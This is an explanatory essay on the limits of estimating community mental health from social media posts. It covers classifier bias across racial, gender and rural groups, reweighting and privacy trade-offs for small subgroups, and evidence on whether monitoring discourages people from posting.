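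The team has some evidence for this. Once they allowed for how rural a county was, counties with more distress in the CDC figures also had higher Twitter scores. The scores may therefore be useful for comparing one rural county with another. But the test didn't measure stigma or broadband, so it can't show that these are the reasons. The explanation also fits the scoring method imperfectly, because each score averages only the tweets that touch on depression. If stigma simply stopped people from mentioning depression, there would be fewer such tweets, but the average of the rest needn't fall. Perhaps rural users also describe their distress more mildly.

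A health department that relied on the Twitter scores would probably send its extra counsellors to cities, although the CDC figures suggest that rural counties need them more. The index would reinforce this mistake because rural counties score higher on life satisfaction and sense of purpose. The department could also misread changes over time. If an anti-stigma campaign persuaded rural residents to talk about depression, the score might rise, and the campaign would appear to have made people more depressed.

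Iacus and colleagues say that their index measures public expression, not how common an illness is, and they advise users to check it against surveys. That is good advice, but needing this check makes the index less useful in places that have no survey.

### People who never enter the average

The index includes only tweets with a location attached, about 1–2% of all tweets, and leaves out everyone who wasn't on Twitter. Mangalik and colleagues reached many more people by also using the locations in user profiles, but counted each user only in weeks when that person posted at least three times. Since people often post less when they feel low, someone who normally tweets every day could drop out of the county's average in the weeks when their score would have raised it.

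Studies often require a minimum number of posts per user. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Mental Health Self-Disclosure Becomes Visible*, started with 83,140 Reddit accounts whose posts suggested a disclosed diagnosis, and ended with 739. Many of the others probably hadn't disclosed one, since the search matched phrases that people also use in other ways. The team also required at least 20 posts, which was reasonable because they wanted to track how each person's language changed over time, but it means that their results don't describe people who post rarely.

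Ma and colleagues also tested whether posts that expressed more difficulty got more attention. Of 360 correlations between what users wrote and the votes and comments they received, only 9 were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. This is a reason not to select posts by popularity, as researchers sometimes do to remove junk, because a post that nobody answered may have come from somebody in serious trouble.

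The eating-disorder study by Chu and colleagues left out some members in another way. The researchers assigned users to communities based on whom they retweeted, but trained their models only on original tweets, not retweets or replies. Someone who only retweeted could therefore belong to the community labelled "pro-eating-disorder" without contributing any text to its model.

### When depression reads differently

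Even people who post often may be left out if the software can't recognise their distress. The clearest evidence comes from *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024), which recruited 868 Americans, half of them Black and half white, and matched the two groups on age and gender. All had agreed to share their Facebook posts and filled in a nine-question depression questionnaire.

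White participants who were more depressed used words like "I" and "me" more often, as in many earlier studies, but this link did not appear among Black participants. Black participants also used these words more often overall, so a program that treats "I" as a sign of depression could overestimate how depressed they are and still be unable to tell which of them were depressed. Five groups of words for negative feelings, including worthlessness and despair, were also linked to depression only in white participants.

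The team then trained one model on white participants' posts and another on a similar amount of text from Black participants. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual questionnaire scores.

| Model trained on | Tested on white participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| White participants' posts | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black participants' posts | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Predictions with a correlation of 0.39 account for about 15% of the variation in scores, and those with a correlation of 0.13 account for less than 2%. Training a model on data from the group it fails on is the usual remedy, but it didn't help here. A more advanced language model gave the same pattern.

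Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black people's language, or may show in ways they didn't measure, such as tone of voice. In a published reply, *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, De Freitas (2024) thinks the setting is a likelier reason, because Facebook posts are very public and people who already face racism have good reason to keep their distress for private conversations. De Freitas adds that newer models, trained on far more text, may understand Black people's writing better, and that Black Americans differ a great deal among themselves. Rai told Penn Today that stigma might be the reason, or that the software might need more data from Black users.

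A better model would help if the signs are in the posts, but not if Black users keep their distress off Facebook. In that case, community estimates would leave them out much as they leave out rural residents who don't tweet about depression. Either way, depression could rise seriously in a county with many Black residents and hardly change the county's score. In the Science News article *Language models may miss signs of depression in Black people's Facebook posts*, De Choudhury says that if monitoring programs do miss depression in this way, "there are profound public health implications."

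An earlier paper, *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* (Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze, 2021), had similar findings. It examined two widely used Twitter datasets of people who had announced a depression diagnosis, along with comparison users. White people and women were over-represented in both datasets, and the training portion of one had no Hispanic men.

The researchers trained a classifier on each dataset and measured its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, for different groups. In the smaller dataset, it scored 0.77 for white women and 0.41 for women of colour. In the larger one, it scored highest for women of colour (0.91) but only 0.45 for men of colour, compared with 0.83 for white men. The results conflict, probably because both datasets included so few people of colour. The team had to combine Black, Asian and Hispanic users into one group, and it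 inferred everyone's race and gender from their tweets, so some of the labels are wrong.

Aguirre and colleagues also tried balancing the larger dataset so that each group was the same size. This narrowed the gaps, but mainly by making the classifier worse for everyone else. The score for men of colour rose only from 0.45 to 0.48, while the score for white women fell from 0.84 to 0.69.

### Do newer models close the gap?

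No published study appears to have repeated Rai and colleagues' experiment with a current model, but related work suggests that the problem has shrunk but not disappeared. *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (Junias, Kini and Chaspari, 2025) tested GPT-4o-mini on transcripts of clinical interviews. The model detected depression better than an older one did, particularly in Hispanic participants, and the gap between men and women narrowed. Racial gaps remained, and neither giving the model more examples nor telling it to treat everyone equally reduced them. These results may not carry over to social media posts, since people may say more to an interviewer than to their Facebook friends.

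Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026), in *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, took 1,198 posts from Reddit forums for men, women, non-binary people, veterans, mothers and fathers. They paid 321 people to judge how distressed the writer of each post was. Some raters belonged to the group the forum served and knew where the post came from, while the others were outsiders who did not know the source. The researchers then compared language models' judgements with the group's own.

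Smaller models that anyone can download rated distress higher than the group did on 27% of posts in the men's forum, but on 40% to 42% in the forums for women, non-binary people and veterans. Using these models to rank the forums by distress would therefore partly rank them by the size of the models' errors. Telling the models which community a post came from reduced this overrating but made them miss more real distress. In the women's forum, the share of posts they rated too low rose by 9 percentage points.

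Larger models were no more consistent. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated distress too high on 28.5% of posts and too low on 9%. Claude Opus 4 rated it too high on 10% and too low on 34%, while GPT-5 erred about equally in both directions. A forum could look healthier just because a researcher switched models. All three models now have successors, which may do better.

The group's judgement isn't a diagnosis either. On a smaller, random sample of posts, outside raters thought that 86% of the posts they considered distressed in the veterans' forum were seeking support, compared with 63% when veterans did the rating. Veterans may understand their forum better, or they may share a habit of self-reliance that stops them from recognising a request for help. Aquilina and colleagues can't separate the effect of belonging to a group from the effect of knowing where a post came from, because only the insiders were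 told the source.

### One correction for different groups

These differences undermine the correction that works well for totals, because it assumes the same error rates for everybody. Suppose a county has three groups, and 10% of the people in each are depressed. The health department assumes that its software has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, but this is true only for the group whose writing resembles the training data.

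| How the group writes | Real sensitivity | Real specificity | Rate after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| In ways the software often mistakes for distress | 80% | 85% | 16% |
| In ways that hide distress from the software | 40% | 90% | 4% |

The department would conclude that depression was four times as common in one group as in another, when there was no difference. It would also underestimate changes. If the true rate in the bottom group doubled from 10% to 20%, the corrected rate would rise only from about 4% to 9%.

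The errors can be hard to see in an overall figure. If 70% of the county's users belonged to the top group and 30% to the middle one, the corrected county rate would be 12%, close to the true rate. Comparing neighbourhoods would then be riskier than reporting one county total, although local comparisons are a main reason to use social media data.

Real error rates can differ by much more than five points. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, tested software that detects emotions in tweets from Los Angeles. Black annotators who speak African American English, a variety with its own grammar and vocabulary, labeled the tweets that used many of its features. A popular program called SpanEmo detected anger in 25% of the non-angry tweets in general American English and 60% of those in African American English, so its specificity for anger fell from 75% to 40%.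 GPT-4o-mini made fewer such mistakes overall, but was 2.8 times as likely to make them on African American English as on general American English.

When the team ran the software on 2.7 million tweets, anger scores were higher in neighbourhoods with more Black residents, with a correlation of 0.27. Some of that difference could be real, since those residents may have had more to be angry about. But the labelled sample shows that the software errs in this direction, and averaging doesn't remove an error that most of a neighbourhood's tweets share. The exact figures are uncertain because only three annotators spoke the dialect. The software measured anger, not depression, but a depression score that counted angry or profane words as signs of distress could have the same error.

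### Choosing the typical tweet and the usual answer

Researchers who collect everybody's posts can still lose minorities within a community when they filter the posts. Chu and colleagues kept at most 10,000 tweets per community, using the language model BERTweet to score how predictable each tweet was. Their filter favoured predictable wording and so worked against people who write unusually.

BERTweet was trained on English tweets, so it probably predicts text in other languages poorly. The filter may therefore have removed most of what the Spanish and Portuguese clusters in the pro-eating-disorder community wrote, even though the label still applied to those clusters. The researchers don't report which languages were in the final training data.

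The questionnaire stage narrowed the result again, because the researchers kept only the most common of each model's 50 answers to a question. If a model represented its community perfectly, and 20 of its 50 answers showed a severe fear of gaining weight while 30 showed none, the majority vote would record no fear, as it would for a community where nobody was afraid. Reporting how many of the 50 answers fell into each category would have avoided this loss, although it still wouldn't have shown how many members felt that way.

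Chu and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians have under-diagnosed eating disorders in Black and Hispanic adolescents, partly because of a stereotype that patients are white girls. They warn that their models could learn this bias but leave testing for it to future work. Their method favours what is typical at each step, so if Black and Hispanic members describe the illness differently from the majority, the models could miss them for much the same reason that clinicians did.

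### Giving more weight to those who are present

Researchers usually correct an unrepresentative sample by reweighting it to match the census, as Mangalik and colleagues did for their counties. This puts each age group in the right proportion, but it assumes that older people who tweet are like those who don't. A retired person who tweets every day may well have better internet access, and perhaps more company, than a neighbour who has never been online.

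Reweighting can't recover information missing from the scores. If software barely detects depression in Black users' posts, giving those users more weight makes the county's score less sensitive to depression. If a sample includes no Hispanic men, reweighting can't add them.

Researchers also need to know who belongs to which group. Iacus and colleagues say they can't reweight their index because they have no reliable information on users' age or sex. Aguirre and colleagues inferred race from word use with a program that was right about 82% of the time. Such a program is most likely to fail on people who don't write like others in their group. It also infers another sensitive trait about individuals who never agreed to it. An online community usually has no census to match.

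Combining small counties until they have enough users makes it possible to include rural areas, but the estimates still leave out residents who don't post. If one county provides 150 of a pooled group's 200 users, the estimate mostly describes that county. If people throughout the group are reluctant to mention depression, pooling makes the underestimate more precise but no smaller.

### Smaller groups, weaker privacy

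Publishing separate figures for each group would stop a good overall average from hiding a bad one for a particular group, but it conflicts with privacy. If 12% of a county's 200 users are Black, the figure for Black residents would rest on 24 people. In the earlier example of 200 people scored from 0 to 100, the sampling uncertainty was about 1.4 points and the noise added for differential privacy was about half a point. For 24 people, each would be about 4 points.

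Separate figures for Black men and Black women would be based on about 12 people each, with roughly 6 points of sampling uncertainty and 8 points of noise added to protect privacy. A department could leave out the noise, but then someone who knew most of the 12 might work out something about the rest. A county with this population would need nearly 1,700 users in total to include 200 Black users, and few counties have that many.

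Researchers often merge groups, as Aguirre and colleagues did with people of colour. This protects privacy and makes the estimates more stable, but it can hide the differences that subgroup figures should show.

It would probably be better to measure the software's error rates for each group once, using volunteers who have seen a clinician, and publish those rates rather than weekly figures for every group. A department could then correct for each group separately, or at least know which comparisons to avoid. Finding enough volunteers is the obstacle. Junias and colleagues' interviews included nine depressed African American participants and only three depressed Hispanic ones. With three people, measured sensitivity can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

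More labelled posts from a group may also help. Chapagain, Cascalheira and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Minority Stress Detection with Transformers*, studied how LGBTQ+ people on Reddit describe the stress of prejudice and of hiding their identity, often in phrases particular to their communities. Models trained on thousands of labelled posts detected this stress better than GPT-4o did from a few examples. Rai and colleagues' failure with Black participants' posts suggests that this won't always work.

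### Asking the people concerned

Members can explain things that a model gets wrong, such as a dark joke that everyone in the forum understands. In *Ethics of the Use of Social Media as Training Data*, Jaiswal, Shah and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers should hold design sessions with a community before building a model for it, and should separately ask individuals for permission to use their data. They wrote the paper after deleting their own autism model, and think autistic people should help develop such tools from the start or lead the work.

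Consultation may not improve accuracy much. In Aquilina and colleagues' study, raters from the group agreed with the group's overall judgement 82% of the time, compared with 80.5% for outsiders. Since insiders disagreed with their own group on nearly a fifth of posts, a few representatives can't speak for everybody. The people who come to design sessions are also likely to be the confident, active members who already post the most.

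A survey can reach residents who never post, provided that researchers choose them at random and not through the platform. If the true rate is 15%, a survey of 400 people would usually come within about 3.5 points of it. That is too imprecise to detect the 3-point difference between the most urban and most rural counties by comparing one county of each kind, but a department could survey many rural counties together. A survey would take longer than collecting tweets. Some residents would still hide their distress, but others who would never mention it on Twitter might report it on an anonymous form.

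## Whether monitoring makes people stop talking

Community estimates already miss people who never post, and monitoring may add to their number. Critics fear a chilling effect, in which people who expect software to analyse their posts hold back or leave. Members of a support forum would then lose a place to talk frankly, and people who only read the forum would find fewer frank answers. The estimates would also become less accurate, because the remaining posts would no longer show how the members as a whole were doing.

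If monitoring makes distressed people more likely than others to stop posting, a community's measured depression rate could fall and be mistaken for an improvement. Suppose a forum has 1,000 active members, 300 of them distressed, and a health agency announces that it will track the forum's depression rate. If a fifth of the distressed members and one in twenty of the others stop posting, 240 of the remaining 905 are distressed, and the rate falls from 30% to 26.5%.

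*Ethical Issues in Using Twitter for Public Health Surveillance and Research* (Conway, 2014) sorted the ethical concerns raised in 13 papers into a taxonomy. Under privacy, it lists the "panopticon effect", the risk that public health monitoring will change how people behave on Twitter. The name comes from a prison designed so that inmates can never tell whether a guard is watching, and so behave as if one always is. Conway found this concern in only one of the 13 papers, a 2013 conference paper on network security that also discussed profiling job applicants. The taxonomy has a separate entry for the difference between monitoring a population and diagnosing individuals, but doesn't connect it to the panopticon effect.

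### Fear is easier to find than silence

Most of the evidence is what people say they fear. When Samaritans launched Radar, a post on the media law blog Inforrm listed worries about it, including that it would put vulnerable people off Twitter. Chu and colleagues raised much the same concern about profiling communities, but neither source gave figures.

*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) quotes the legal scholar Daniel Solove on why figures are scarce. If courts took people's word for it, anyone could establish a chilling effect by claiming one. But demanding proof is often unreasonable, since nobody can show what a person would otherwise have said. The US Supreme Court has leaned towards demanding proof. In 1972 it ruled that a "subjective" chill wasn't enough to bring a case against army surveillance, and in 2013 it dismissed a similar challenge as too speculative.

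### Facebook users who knew researchers were watching

Facebook archives offer a way round the problem because they show how people posted before anyone was studying them. *Observer Effect in Social Media Use* (Saha, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) analysed the Facebook data of 316 US information workers who had joined a larger study between January and July 2018. The participants agreed to share this data, and the researchers told them to carry on posting as usual. On average, the data covered 82 months before enrolment and five months after.

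The researchers used questionnaires on personality and other traits to sort the participants into five groups. For each group, they fitted a forecasting model to past posts, allowing for trends and seasons, and used it to predict posting for the 100 days after enrolment. They treated the gap between the forecast and what people posted as the effect of being observed.

| Group, as the researchers describe it | First two weeks | Over 100 days | Change in language |
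|---|---|---|---|
| Routine-oriented | 44% fewer posts | Moved back towards the forecast | Less "I", more "we" |
| Emotionally stable and innovative | 26% fewer posts | Moved back towards the forecast | More about family and friends |
| Withdrawn and prone to stress | 36% more posts | 17% more posts | Less about feelings, family and friends |
| Positive and friendly | 70% more posts | 24% more posts | More positive emotion, less negative |
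| Curious and adventurous | Posts 41% shorter | More posts | Less "I", more negative emotion |

Once monitored, two groups posted less and then recovered, while others posted more. The most worrying result for mental health research is that the withdrawn, stress-prone group posted more often but used fewer words for anger and anxiety and fewer first-person pronouns. Software that treats such words as signs of depression would probably have rated this group as healthier after they enrolled, although nothing suggests that they were.

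To check whether such changes were common anyway, Saha and colleagues repeated the analysis on 150 random sets of pre-enrolment dates. One group showed a false effect in two of the sets, another in one, and the other three in none. This is a good test, but it can't rule out causes specific to 2018. News of the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke that March, in the middle of recruitment, and some participants may have been reacting to it. The study had no comparison group of people who hadn't enrolled.

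The participants had also volunteered, and most were offered money or a chance to win some. Anyone deeply uncomfortable with sharing their posts could refuse, so the study may understate how people react to monitoring they didn't choose. On the other hand, participants in the larger study also received sensors and filled in surveys, which would have reminded them that researchers were watching. A forum member, by contrast, might forget about the software within a week.

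Other research on whether being observed changes behaviour is mixed. *How we browse* (2021) recorded people's web browsing for two weeks, and only 2 of 31 participants reported changing their behaviour. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) examined 19 studies of whether taking part in research changes what people do, and called for new concepts to study the question.

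### Wikipedia after the Snowden disclosures

Penney's own study covers people who hadn't volunteered to be studied. In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents, leaked by US National Security Agency (NSA) contractor Edward Snowden, that revealed mass surveillance of the internet. Penney asked whether people then avoided reading about terrorism on Wikipedia. He took a government list of terrorism-related keywords, found 48 matching articles, and counted their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014, about 81 million in total.

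Average monthly views were 19.5% lower after the disclosures. Penney fitted one line to the months before June 2013 and another to the months after, much as Mangalik and colleagues did for the first COVID-19 cases. The gap between the lines was about 30% of the previous month's views, or just under 25% without the article on Hamas, which drew far more traffic during two wars in Gaza. Views had been rising by about 41,000 a month and afterwards fell by about 26,000 a month.

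Total traffic to English Wikipedia also dropped by about 15% that June, so at most 10 of the 25 percentage points could be due to fear of surveillance. Penney also compared the 30 most privacy-sensitive articles with articles on domestic security agencies and on infrastructure such as bridges. After a statistical correction, views fell by 25% for the sensitive articles, 7% for the security articles and about 2% for the infrastructure articles.

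Penney later gave evidence in a lawsuit that Wikipedia's parent foundation brought against the NSA, and the government hired a statistician to reply. Salzberg (2019), in *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, pointed out that views of the 48 articles peaked in April 2013 and were already falling in May, before Snowden's disclosures. Penney's method assumed a single break in June, so it would tend to attribute an earlier change to the disclosures. Salzberg also found no long-term decline in data running to 2018.

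The early fall in readership is the most damaging objection. Salzberg suggests that the Boston Marathon bombing may have caused the April peak. If so, interest in terrorism would have faded over the following weeks, which would also explain why articles about bridges didn't lose readers in the same way. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) praised Penney's care but noted that he had counted only desktop views, at a time when readers were moving to phones. This omission probably matters less, because the comparison articles should have lost desktop readers too.

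Penney may still be right that some readers were frightened off, but the size and duration of the effect are very uncertain. The study also concerns reading about terrorism, where people fear the government. Someone deciding whether to post about depression is more likely to worry about an employer, a parent or a police visit.

### Mental health posts after Twitter changed hands

Pal, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *X-pressing Intimacy*, studied what people disclosed about their mental health on Twitter before and after Elon Musk bought it on 27 October 2022. They collected about 824,000 English tweets from January 2018 to February 2023 in which people appeared to describe their own anxiety, depression, bipolar disorder, borderline personality disorder or suicidal experiences. A language model rated the amount of personal detail in each tweet as low, moderate or high, and agreed with human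 raters on 36 of 40 test posts.

After the sale, disclosures became less detailed for three of the five conditions. The share of disclosures with little detail rose by 13.6 percentage points for borderline personality disorder, 5.1 for depression and 3.4 for anxiety. Suicide-related posts became more detailed, and the share that were highly detailed rose by 2 points. When the researchers compared these shifts with a sample of ordinary tweets, only the shift for borderline personality disorder was statistically significant. That comparison is weak because nearly all the ordinary tweets contained little personal detail before and after the sale, so they had almost no room to change.

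The number of posts also gives a rough idea of whether people talked less. Dividing the totals by the number of weeks shows that disclosures of depression fell from about 670 a week to 520, and disclosures of anxiety from about 1,330 to 1,120. Disclosures of borderline personality disorder more than doubled, from about 180 to 420, and the total across all five conditions rose by 14%. The earlier figures are averages over almost five years, so these changes may have begun long before the sale. Users may also have deleted many of their older tweets.

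None of this shows an effect of monitoring. The new owner reinstated suspended accounts and dissolved the company's safety council, and some users left for other sites. People may have shared less because they expected abuse, or those who shared the most may have left. Pal and colleagues say they can't tell whether anyone censored themselves, and they had only three months of tweets from after the sale.

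Words for sadness fell by 18% in these posts, while "I" and similar pronouns rose by 11%. A word-based estimate of the community's mental health could therefore have risen or fallen, depending on which words it used, even if the users' mental health had not changed.

### People with more to lose

Some of the strongest recent reports of silence come from immigrants in the United States. In October 2025 three unions led by the United Auto Workers sued the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security, alleging that the government uses AI to monitor the posts of visa holders and legal residents and punishes people for their views (Bloomberg Government, *Unions Sue Over Trump Targeting Visa Holders’ Online Speech*, 2025). A federal judge had already ruled, in a case brought by university professors, that targeting noncitizens at universities violated the First Amendment (The Intercept,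 2025). The unions' case is undecided, but on 1 October 2026 a judge refused the government's request to dismiss it, according to EFF (2026), a digital rights group whose lawyers represent the unions.

The unions surveyed their members for the lawsuit. EFF reports that over 60% of UAW respondents and over 30% of Communications Workers of America respondents who had heard of the surveillance said they had changed what they did online. Among noncitizens, the figures were over 80% and over 40%.

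One side in a lawsuit gathered these self-reports, and members who had changed their behaviour were probably more willing to answer. The difference between noncitizens and other members is harder to dismiss, because noncitizens could lose their visas or be deported. It suggests that people hold back more when they personally have more to lose, which is a reason to expect them to hold back less when software estimates the mental health of a whole community rather than of individuals.

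### Whether a community estimate chills less

An estimate of a forum's depression rate doesn't lead to a police visit or, as with Meta's alerts, a message to a teenager's parents. One person's posts barely change the estimate, so members have little reason to avoid posting about a bad week. People also tend to say they prefer community-level monitoring to monitoring of individuals.

Members can't check whether they are being monitored individually or as a community. The software reads the same posts either way, and some methods score every user before averaging. A promise to publish only the average reassures people who trust whoever makes it. Two of the Twitter users in Mikal and colleagues' focus groups found even the monitoring of overall rates "creepy".

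*Stop the Chill* (2026), by the US policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that scoring the sentiment of whole populations discourages speech, and calls for Congress to stop federally funded police forces from buying tools that do it. The tools it describes scan everybody in order to flag viewpoints to the police, so they are closer to individual inference on a huge scale than to a published average. But the argument shows that calling monitoring "population-level" may do little to reassure the people being monitored.

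Unlike an individual score, a high community score could lead a platform to close a whole forum, even to members who never posted anything worrying. Individual members have little reason to censor themselves to prevent this, because one person's silence would hardly change the score. Moderators have much more reason to act. They could ban the bleakest posts or move the forum somewhere private, and the members in the worst state would be the first to lose their audience.

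Monitoring communities probably frightens individuals less than monitoring individual users does, but it could lead whole forums to restrict what people say. This is a guess, because no published study appears to have compared the two.

### A study that could find out

With moderators' agreement, researchers could test whether monitoring makes people stop talking by randomly assigning forums to one of three announcements. Members of some forums would learn that researchers were storing their posts for a study of language. Others would learn that software would also publish a monthly depression rate for the forum, and the rest that it would score each member and might offer help to those at risk. Each announcement would have to be true, and members would need an easy way to refuse.

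Randomising forums would be better than randomising individuals, because people in a forum respond to one another. The researchers would compare each forum with a forecast based on its own past, as Saha and colleagues did. They would count posts, replies, deletions and departures, and check whether people still wrote about their own feelings. A regular anonymous questionnaire would help show whether a drop in distressed posts meant that members felt better or had stopped writing about their distress. The researchers would also report how many people refused to take part, since a study of volunteers alone misses the people most put off by monitoring.

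The study would need many forums. If posting in a typical forum differed from its forecast by about 30% for unrelated reasons, a study with 20 forums in each set would reliably detect only differences of about 27 percentage points or more. Detecting a 10-point difference would take about 140 forums in each set. The study also couldn't include an announcement that a platform might close the forum, because no ethics board should let researchers threaten a support group for an experiment.

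### Ways to keep people talking

Supporters of monitoring reply that openness would prevent most of the fear. Telling people may make them more guarded at first, but two of the groups in the Facebook study gradually returned to their usual posting. Secrecy avoids that reaction only until someone finds out, and then people have good reason to distrust the next promise too. Openness works best when there is something reassuring to disclose, such as a rule that nobody outside the research team will see individual scores.

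An opt-out would let members who are anxious about monitoring keep talking, provided they believe it works. Researchers would lose these members' posts, but they would lose them anyway if the members stopped posting, and the forum would lose them too. The members who opt out may well be more distressed than the rest, so researchers should publish how many do.

The most useful safeguard could be to let moderators control the monitoring. They could see the results first, decide whether to publish them and end the project if members began to leave. The platform would also have to promise not to close or hide a forum because of its score, which would remove the main reason for moderators to suppress sad posts. A platform would give up very little by promising this to an ordinary depression forum, but it is unlikely to promise it to a forum that encourages eating disorders. Moderators also can't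 stop outsiders from analysing public posts without asking.
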